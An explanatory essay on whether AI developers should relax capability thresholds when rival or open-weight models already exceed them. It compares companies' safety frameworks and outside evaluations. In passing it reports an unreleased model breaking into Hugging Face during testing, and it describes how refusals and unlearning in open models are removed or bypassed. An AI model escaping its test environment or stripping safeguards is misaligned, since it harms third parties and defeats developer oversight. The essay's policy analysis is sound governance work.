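# Whether capability thresholds should move when rival or open models already exceed them

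## The decision a developer faces when another model has already crossed the line

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance, at which an AI developer promises to add specified safeguards or stop. Anthropic calls these promises "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, stricter safeguards follow. Developers publish their thresholds and planned responses in safety frameworks. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

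A developer's new model may reach a capability threshold that a competitor's model or a freely downloadable one has already reached. The developer promised its safeguards for a dangerous new capability, and it now has to decide whether they still make sense for one that is already available elsewhere.

### A model that helps novices make weapons

The example used throughout is the point at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Several developers have adopted a version of this threshold and have had to act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these people as having something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them "novices" and names the threshold High. OpenAI's details may soon change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its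 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is replacing this April 2025 text.

In both policies, the lower threshold covers known agents, while inventing a new pathogen falls under a separate, higher one. Specialists can already make the known agents, but there are few specialists and hardly any of them want to. The worry is that a model could give the same ability to anyone with a relevant degree, which OpenAI expects would lead to more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups.

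A developer tests a model to find out whether it has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and decides in advance which scores count as a warning. If the results are unclear, it can order slower studies, including work in a real laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools they have, to see what a determined misuser could get out of it. This is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats its result as a lower bound because somebody may later find a better way to draw the capability out.

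Tests rarely give a clear yes on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Companies have thus sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when they could not show that a model was still below it. Anyone who says that a rival has crossed a threshold should therefore state whether the rival demonstrated the capability or only failed to rule it out.

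Crossing can trigger three responses:

- Limits on use. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs filters over questions and answers, watches accounts for misuse, and gives fuller access only to people it has vetted.
- Protection of the weights. The weights are the model's trained parameters. Whoever steals a copy can run the model with none of the developer's filters around it, so the developer tightens its security against theft.
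- A halt. The developer stops training the model, or holds back its release, until it has adequate safeguards.

OpenAI requires the first two at the weapons-help level and will not release the model until the limits on use are good enough. It reserves halting development for a level it calls Critical. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or produce a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. OpenAI has so far reported one model at Critical. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places the Astra model there for cyberattack capability and sets out stronger safeguards for its release.

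### Hosted models and open-weight models

Nearly all of those safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Users reach a hosted model only through the developer's own service, so the developer can see requests, block them, close accounts, and repair a filter after someone gets around it. Hosted safeguards do fail, but the developer can respond the same day. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past protections about half the time, according to figures that developers published for models released up to July 2025, though those attacks did not target weapons filters in particular.

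Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall it. Its only protections are those built into the model, and these are easy to remove. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better, but Bengio and colleagues judge the protections for open-weight models immature overall. OpenAI therefore treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can call for new testing, in which testers retrain the model as an attacker would.

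The effect of another model crossing the line depends on whether its weights are open. If a competitor's hosted model can help a novice make a weapon, a would-be attacker still has to get past the competitor's filters, which the competitor may improve next month. An open-weight model with the same capability makes that help permanently available to anyone with the hardware.

The second case is also realistic. As of November 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, and the gap had been shrinking. If that holds, a frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold should expect a free equivalent to appear within about a year, and this decision will come up for almost every threshold.

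### Uplift, baseline and two kinds of risk

How dangerous a new model looks depends on what it is compared with. Uplift is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over a baseline, which is the world as it would be without the model. That baseline might mean the tools of some past year or the best free models of today.

A new model's measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline a developer chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that people with basic training make 1,000 serious attempts to build a weapon, and that 1 succeeds with the tools of 2021, 9 succeed with today's best free model, and 10 succeed with the developer's new model when nothing filters it. The new model's uplift is 9 successes per 1,000 attempts compared with the tools of 2021, but only 1 compared with the free model.

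Absolute risk is the total risk from a model's use or theft, regardless of what other models exist, while marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what would exist without it. Safety frameworks began with absolute risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for example, committed the company to reducing the risk from a model past a threshold "to acceptable levels", whether or not other developers did the same. The current version allows for both kinds, and Anthropic says it will report absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is small.

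A model can carry a high absolute risk and a low marginal one, and neither measure replaces the other. Even a low marginal risk adds some danger, because the new model may be easier to use than the free model already available, reach many more people, or be better at the one step where novices usually fail.

### Three questions that people often merge

"Should the threshold move?" sounds like a single question, but a developer in this position has three things to decide.

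One question is whether the developer's own model has crossed the threshold, which doesn't depend on what a rival's model can do. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders first decides whether its model has reached the threshold, using evidence on that model. The group considers other companies' models only afterwards, when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The threshold also needs a fixed baseline to stay stable. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared against the best free model of the day instead, every new open-weight release would lower the measured uplift of later models. A model able to walk a novice through the whole process could then count as below the threshold, and the developer would have given up its threshold without announcing a change.

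Another question is whether the threshold is in the right place. Sometimes it is not, and Anthropic has revised several of its own. In October 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it concluded that the capability, at the level specified, did not call for the stricter safeguards. In May 2026 it reworded its threshold for novel weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. Both changes rested on a view of how the capability leads to harm, which is the right kind of reason to move a threshold. Another developer's model crossing the threshold does not by itself show how the harm would come about.

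The other model might provide indirect evidence about where the line should be. If a free model that could really help people build weapons circulated for several years and nobody misused it, that would be some reason to think the line was too low. One year without misuse would be a weak reason, since such attacks are rare and take time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues describe this general problem as an "evidence dilemma," in which capabilities grow quickly and evidence about their risks comes in slowly.

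The last question is whether the promised response is still worth its drawbacks, and here rivals do matter. Constantin's article puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Filters presumably also get in the way of legitimate biologists, which would explain why Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". A developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm that the response prevents, which depends on what an attacker could do without the model.

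The answer may also differ between safeguards. A free model that already explains how to make a known agent reduces the value of a filter on that subject. It reduces the value of protecting the developer's weights from theft much less if the developer's model is stronger in other ways, such as at cyberattacks.

Keeping these questions separate helps a developer be honest as well as clear. The developer can announce that its model has crossed the threshold, that the threshold will stay where it was, and that it is relaxing one particular safeguard for stated reasons. Outsiders can check each of those claims. If the developer instead reports only that the model poses no significant added risk, the public learns neither what the model can do nor which promise has lapsed.

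### The two arguments

The case for taking rivals' models into account starts with what an attacker would do. Someone with a biology degree asks a hosted model for help with a weapon and gets a refusal. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, that person downloads it and asks again. The hosted model's filter has cost the developer money and irritated honest users while preventing very little. Anthropic extends this reasoning to pauses in development, arguing that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. On this view, a developer should spend its effort where it still changes outcomes.

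The argument against relaxing safeguards because rivals have crossed the line is that every developer can reason the same way. Suppose three developers reach the weapons-help level within a few months of one another. Each correctly concludes that, given the other two models, dropping its own safeguards would add only a little danger, and drops them. Three unguarded models are then on the market, which none of the companies would have considered acceptable at the start. Any later developer can use the same reasoning, so a threshold that moves when rivals have crossed it constrains at most the first company to reach it, and even that company can point to the others about to follow. OpenAI acknowledges this danger when it says that any adjustment of its safeguards must avoid "a race to the bottom".

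Much of the disagreement depends on whether the other model's availability is already settled. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, no other developer can undo its release, so it is realistic to count it in the baseline. A competitor with a hosted model is still deciding on its safeguards, and may well be looking at the developer's own safeguards as it does so. In that case, using the competitor's model to justify moving a threshold helps create the conditions that the justification takes as given. The argument for counting open-weight models also requires that the substitute be as good as the developer's model and that the attacker be willing and able to switch to it. Developers often assume both of these conditions, though both need evidence.

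A developer should first check what its own policy allows when a rival has crossed a capability threshold. It should then verify that the other model has crossed it, because the later steps depend on that. If it has, the developer should estimate what the safeguards on its own hosted model still prevent. Releasing open weights needs a separate, stricter decision because it can't be undone, and so does how strongly to protect the weights the developer keeps private.

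Up to that point the company has considered only itself. It then has to add up the risk from all the developers who have crossed the same line, and ask how its own relaxation will look to the next one to cross it. Only after that does it consider whether to pause while rivals continue, because a pause requires the largest sacrifice and its value depends heavily on how the others react. The last option is to bind every developer to the same obligations. OpenAI asks for shared standards of this kind, arguing that companies now make consequential safety decisions without knowing what standards their competitors follow.

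## What company policies allow when a rival has crossed

Several developers have decided in advance what they may do if a rival crosses a capability threshold without adequate protection. Their safety frameworks contain short competitor clauses, which broadly allow a developer to relax its own safeguards if others are reckless. Exactly what a clause permits depends on which event triggers it, who has to confirm that event, how far the safeguards may fall, what the company has to publish, and who approves the change.

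OpenAI's clause, section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, covers most of these points in one paragraph and three conditions.

### What sets off OpenAI's clause

OpenAI explains in the clause that another developer might build or release a model with High or Critical capability and protect it less well than OpenAI has promised to protect its own. That could raise the baseline risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards could then do less to reduce that risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The same reasoning applies in the example of the biology graduate who gets a refusal from a hosted model and downloads a free one.

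The clause applies only if a rival's model has High or Critical capability and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If a competitor reaches High but guards its model as well as OpenAI does, OpenAI has no grounds to relax anything. The change log refers to a system that OpenAI "would assess" as High or Critical, so OpenAI judges the capability on its own scale, even if the competitor calls its model safe or dangerous.

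In OpenAI's full framework, the clause covers a rival that develops or releases such a model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the document, mentions only a release. The narrower wording fits the reasoning better. A rival's unreleased model may be dangerous, since someone could steal it, but until it gets out, would-be attackers can't use it, and OpenAI's filters prevent about as much misuse as they did before.

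The clause also limits any adjustment to the capability area in which the rival crossed the threshold. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A competitor's hacking model without safeguards therefore does not justify weakening OpenAI's biology filters.

The wording is looser within a single area. Suppose a competitor's model is at High for cyberattacks and OpenAI's is at Critical. Read literally, the clause applies, even though an attacker who switched to the competitor's model would be using a weaker one. Only the conditions on how far safeguards may fall would stop OpenAI from treating the two models as equivalent.

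OpenAI itself must "rigorously confirm" that all this has happened before it adjusts anything. The framework doesn't define "rigorously" or require an outside evaluator. Its only indication of what evidence counts is that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group looks at "any public evidence of the safeguards applied" when it considers other companies' deployments. For an open-weight model that may be enough, because anyone can download the model and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Public evidence about a hosted competitor is limited, because a company can monitor accounts and ban users without disclosing how.

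OpenAI says it doesn't know what standards its competitors follow. If that's true, it would have trouble rigorously confirming that a competitor's hosted model lacks comparable safeguards. It would then find the clause hard to invoke honestly, except in response to an open-weight model or a competitor whose failures had become public.

### How far the safeguards may fall

If the trigger is confirmed, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, but only if it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is a marginal test, since OpenAI compares the risk after the rival's release with the risk if it also relaxed its own safeguards.

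OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully". In the invented figures used earlier, 9 of 1,000 attempts to build a weapon succeed with the best free model and 10 succeed with the developer's unfiltered model. If every attacker the filter blocks switches to the free model, removing the filter adds one success per 1,000 attempts. Under the framework's wording, that could count as a small change to an existing risk or as a meaningful one, since a single extra success might kill thousands of people, which is the harm the framework was written to prevent.

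OpenAI's policy also requires the company to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information to back up that claim. This minimum is lower when the other developer's safeguards are weaker.

If a competitor's hosted model has refusals and little else, OpenAI could drop its identity checks but would have to keep some monitoring to remain more protective. If the other model is open-weight and users can strip out its refusals in an afternoon, a hosted service with refusals alone would already be more protective.

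The floor restrains OpenAI least when the rival is open-weight, which is also when the trigger is easiest to confirm. Nearly all the restraint then comes from the condition on overall risk, which is not quantified. The wording also assumes one rival. If three developers have crossed with safeguards of different quality, OpenAI does not specify whose safeguards its own must exceed.

It is unclear whether the clause lets OpenAI loosen its promise to halt. For a model at Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This promise appears in a column headed as safeguard guidelines, so one could argue that a rival's unguarded Critical model lets OpenAI adjust the halt along with everything else. One could also argue that a halt is what happens when safeguards are missing, and so is not a "level of safeguards" that can go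 up or down. The text supports either argument, and the difference matters because a halt is the most demanding measure in the framework.

Second, OpenAI plans for misaligned models, meaning ones that cause harm on their own initiative, as well as for malicious users. For a model at High in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment even for large-scale use inside the company. The substitution argument has little force here, because an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can go to a competitor, but a model that breaks out of OpenAI's test environment does its damage whatever competitors do. Constantin describes a real case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in 2026.

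The clause covers all safeguards, with no exception for this kind. An honest assessment of overall risk should still rule out relaxing this kind in almost every case. But the people making that assessment will be under pressure to release, so it would be safer to write the exception into the clause.

The framework also does not commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards if the competitor repairs its own, and it sets no expiry date for adjustments. OpenAI does promise to review the whole framework at least once a year.

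### What OpenAI must publish and who decides

The third condition is that OpenAI "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment. OpenAI's summary post lists this among the steps that come before any adjustment. OpenAI does not have to name the rival, publish the tests that confirmed the crossing, or release its estimate of the added risk.

OpenAI's ordinary reporting rules fill part of this gap. For major releases, the company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, plus information about safeguards for models past the High threshold. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. An outsider would probably learn that OpenAI had relaxed its requirements and roughly what safeguards remained, but would not get enough detail to repeat the assessment.

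An adjustment needs no special approval. It goes through the same procedure as any other decision under the framework:

- The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs.
- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation.
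- The Safety and Security Committee of the Board can review the decision and demand reports, and the Board itself can reverse it.

The only body that can overrule the chief executive therefore acts after the decision, and only if it chooses to. OpenAI could have required more oversight in this one case. The chief executive decides whether a rival's recklessness justifies weaker safeguards but also answers for the company's revenue, and the evidence about the rival comes from the company's own staff. The framework lets the advisory group decide whether to consult outside experts. Employees have some leverage, since any of them can request a summary of the group's recommendation and report a suspected violation.

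### A route with no conditions attached

OpenAI also considers rivals at an earlier point. Before every release of a model past High, the advisory group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under Section 4.2 of the framework, the group weighs the model's capability, the ways harm could occur, the strength of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments.

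Under the competitor clause, OpenAI lowers the level of protection it requires. Under section 4.2, the requirement stays the same, but the group considers the state of the market when judging whether safeguards meet it. In practice, the same weak filter could pass under either rule. If the group found a filter good enough partly because a free model offers the same help, it would have taken a rival into account without the rigorous confirmation, minimum level of protection, or announcement that the clause requires.

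A more charitable reading is that section 4.2 only covers gathering evidence, and that any decision to accept less because of a rival must then go through the clause. OpenAI may well have intended this, but the document would need one more sentence to require it.

This flexibility was new in 2025, or at least newly written down. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The 2025 framework removed the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational role. It also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method OpenAI now calls flawed. Both changes had decent technical reasons, but they also replaced a ceiling on the model's own rating with a judgement about whether its safeguards are sufficient, which a competitor's release can influence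 much more easily.

Fortune reported that some specialists in AI safety and security praised OpenAI for publishing the update, for its clearer risk categories, and for its attention to threats such as models that replicate themselves, while others objected. OpenAI described the new material on rivals as a clarification of its "focus on marginal risk".

Neither route moves the threshold, which for weapons help keeps its 2021 baseline. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger at all is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. Because that comparison leaves out frontier AI, a competitor's model cannot remove a danger from the list by making the harm possible. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI measures a model's help against what its own researchers could do in 2024.

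### The legal framework beside it

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document on the same risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It contains no competitor clause. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk.

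The legal document also sets a much lower bar for serious harm. It covers a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That is well short of the severe harm that OpenAI is meant to avoid adding to under the competitor clause. A relaxation could therefore pass the clause's test and still raise a problem under the legal document.

It is unclear how much this would restrain OpenAI. The company decides what risk is acceptable, and its assessments may draw on market analyses and insights from other deployed models, so rivals could still influence the decision. It would help, however, that OpenAI has to write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. If the justification were that a competitor's unguarded model already offers the same help,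 one obvious condition would be the competitor fixing its filters. The competitor clause has no similar requirement.

The two documents coexist. When OpenAI (2026) published the second, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI's planned rewrite, announced in August 2026, would change that foundation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described there. OpenAI's own wording was milder. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and that it needed a broader approach. It gave no date and did not mention the competitor clause.

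OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November 2026. Its publications in the meantime suggest that the old one is still in force:

- On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework.
- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said a framework to codify them was still in the works.
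- On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest models, still contained a "Preparedness Assessment". The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its findings: both models rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.
- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

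The competitor clause is therefore still in place, mainly because nothing has replaced the document that contains it. It is unclear whether the rewrite will keep it.

The delay also makes the clause harder to check. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. The 2025 text gives detailed example safeguards for High, while for Critical it says only that development must halt until OpenAI has specified some. OpenAI has since described its Critical safeguards in separate posts, and it keeps revising them. Outsiders could most easily check a promise to announce any lowering of the required level if one agreed statement set out that level. For Critical, they would now have to piece it together from several announcements.

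### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI is not publicly known to have invoked the clause for any hosted model. A valid use requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is some evidence that OpenAI hasn't made an open adjustment. Most of what it did in the second half of 2026 also moved toward more caution. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

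CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave only a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. For GPT-6.2, the company said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". These measures would be odd if OpenAI thought competitors had made its safeguards pointless.

This evidence is limited because the advisory group's decision to accept a safeguard under section 4.2, partly because of what other companies offer, would not be announced. A developer can also relax one safeguard while strengthening most of the others. Finding such a case would require searching the detailed safety reports for places where a rival's capability is given as a reason.

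### How other companies handle the same event

Anthropic had provisions of this kind before OpenAI did, and it has changed them more often. Its first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under that policy, Anthropic would have consulted governments first and made its case in public as far as possible.

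The October 2024 version replaced this with a much more ordinary trigger, in a note to the main text. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the United States government to regulate.

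That note was easier to trigger than OpenAI's clause, because a rival only had to be close to crossing. It also did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival. But it called for Anthropic to admit how dangerous the overall situation had become, while OpenAI has to admit only that it made an adjustment. The duty to lobby for regulation also addressed the problem itself, though nobody could easily check whether Anthropic had argued hard enough.

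In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping an earlier pledge to pause and separating what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also moved the comparison with rivals from a note into its ordinary reasoning about risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the company must now do extra analysis and get approval from its Board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the Board. Approval doesn't make the analysis right, but it prevents the chief executive from deciding alone. OpenAI has no equivalent step.

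Four other companies' frameworks, published in February 2025, account for rivals less visibly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has something close to a competitor clause. The company argues that some protections lose much of their social value unless all relevant developers adopt them, and it warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others do. It attaches no conditions like OpenAI's.

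The remaining three companies built the comparison into the assessment of the model itself. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), the test is whether a model gives a non-expert material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its name with OpenAI's legal document, covers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models.

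The table sets these texts next to one another. Companies revise their frameworks often, so each row describes the version of the date given.

| Framework | Where rivals come in | What can change | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards in that capability area | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; stay more protective than the rival |
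| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Marginal risk plays a major role in a decision | The company's judgement of whether the risk is acceptable | Extra analysis; approval by Board and Trust |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Whether the company adopts the protections it recommends | None comparable to OpenAI's |
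| Meta, February 2025 | Other means already enable the same catastrophe | Whether the model counts as critical | Part of the definition |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give the same help | The capability rating of the model | Part of the assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or tools already give the same uplift | Whether the model reaches the threshold | Part of the definition |

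To compare these policies, suppose a free model appears that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and each company then finishes a hosted model of about the same ability. OpenAI would still rate its model High, because its policy compares models with a 2021 baseline. It would owe the full safeguards unless it invoked its clause on rival models and told the public, or quietly counted the free model when judging whether its safeguards were sufficient.

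Amazon could count the free model as a publicly available tool. The new model would then offer little beyond it and might not reach the threshold, in which case Amazon would not have to add safeguards or announce anything. Microsoft could reach a lower rating in a similar way. Meta could conclude that its model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything, although the model might still fall under the stricter handling Meta prescribes one level below critical.

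These companies may not intend this result. "Beyond publicly available tools" is a natural way to exclude information that a search engine would find, and in early 2025 it may have been meant to do only that. But the phrase includes no date, and adding a fixed year, as OpenAI did, would keep the threshold from moving.

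## Checking the claim that another model has crossed

OpenAI's clause does not spell out what rigorous confirmation involves. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe that a rival has crossed could do the following:

1. Write down the capability and the level, in the words of its own safety framework, before anyone runs a test.
2. Choose tests that measure that capability, and commit to the whole set in advance.
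3. Run its own model and the rival's with equal effort, meaning the same tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and with its own filters switched off.
4. Test the rival's model in the form in which an attacker would meet it.
5. Decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, and publish the uncertainty along with the scores.

A claim that a rival's model has crossed a threshold needs a positive demonstration. Companies have treated their own models as past a threshold when they could not rule it out, which leads to stronger safeguards. If a developer applied the same rule to a rival's model, doubt would justify weaker safeguards, and the less the developer knew, the more it could relax them.

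The wording causes trouble when a model can do something only occasionally. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 runs, while the strongest closed models finished it in 6 and 7.

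Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a model that can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own. If one success is enough, K3 has crossed the threshold, and the two institutes conclude that it is capable of such attacks once someone has given it initial access to the network. If the model must succeed most of the time, K3 falls well short. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards benefits from applying the looser standard to K3 and the stricter one to its own model, so it has to use the same standard for both.

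The loose standard has some merit because attackers can try again. With a 1 in 10 chance of success per run, ten runs give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But a real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The tests also have to cover the step at which attackers get stuck. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the capabilities needed at such steps "bottleneck capabilities". Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which makes the GLM family of open-weight models. In the weapons example, a free model might answer planning questions as well as the developer's model does and still leave a novice stuck in the laboratory. A test made up only of planning questions would then rate the two models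 as equal.

### Open-weight and hosted rivals

An open-weight model is easier to check, since outsiders can repeat a test and catch a mistake. It is harder to choose which version to test, because an attacker will remove the built-in refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it with further training, since ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. Most attackers would not have to do this work themselves, because once one skilled team has removed the safeguards and put the altered model online, ordinary users can download it.

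For the weapons-help threshold, a developer would train the refusals out of the open-weight model, give it the tools an attacker could assemble, and run it through the same tests as the developer's own model. The developer would need to keep the altered copy on secured machines because it would be dangerous. Other people can add to an open-weight model's abilities after the test, so a model that falls short this month may cross the threshold later.

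A rival's hosted model is much harder to judge, because an outside tester can only test the model and its filters together. If the tester gets no useful answer, either the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. A claim under OpenAI's clause requires both that the rival's model is capable and that its safeguards are weak. An outsider can establish both at once only by getting dangerous help through an ordinary account. If the filters block that help, the tester learns little about the model's capability, but the case for relaxing safeguards is then weak anyway.

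Even governments can run only limited tests on a model hosted by someone else. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, and government institutes issued their assessment between those dates. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code, so for that purpose the hosted version was no more restricted than downloaded weights would be. But the hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests, and the overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based on a single set of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wide.

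The alternative is to rely on the rival's own safety report. The rival chose the tests and how much effort to put into them, and an outsider usually cannot repeat them. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American hosted models with their safeguards disabled, but a competitor could hardly expect that access. A hosted model may also change without notice. Tse and colleagues want a developer to re-test whenever it materially changes the training data, the tools, the later stages of training or the form of release, and a competitor would see few of those changes.

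### What outside testers have found

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) compares open and closed models on one dangerous skill, hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and matched each with the earlier closed models that did about as well.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work that a data analyst with little security knowledge might manage to work that takes ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task within a fixed budget. The second was a small number of simulated networks, including the one used for the 32-step attack, with ten runs per model.

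On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro like one released five months before it. Both lagged further on the networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not the best available when it was released. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

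Refusals were hardly an obstacle. V4-Pro turned down some of the hacking tasks, and AISI got past this by asking again.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there were few networks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are. The closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those on the same schedule. It also warns against drawing inferences from these results to other capabilities, so a developer could not use them to argue that GLM-5.2 helps people make weapons.

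CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese models, mostly on several subjects at once. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fixed the benchmarks in advance, ran the model on hardware it rented, and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It then used a method from educational testing to estimate a single ability level for each model. In this method, each task has a difficulty, and a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and that difficulty.

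On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. Both sets of numbers may be correct, since DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report and CAISI added others, including some that no developer could have trained on. Outsiders could discover the discrepancy because the weights were public. If DeepSeek had only hosted the model, the two-month figure might have gone unchallenged.

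A third estimate covers general ability. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Their index combines many public benchmarks, and they expect it to understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind a private test called WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, correcting for it would bring Epoch AI's estimate close to CAISI's estimate of eight months.

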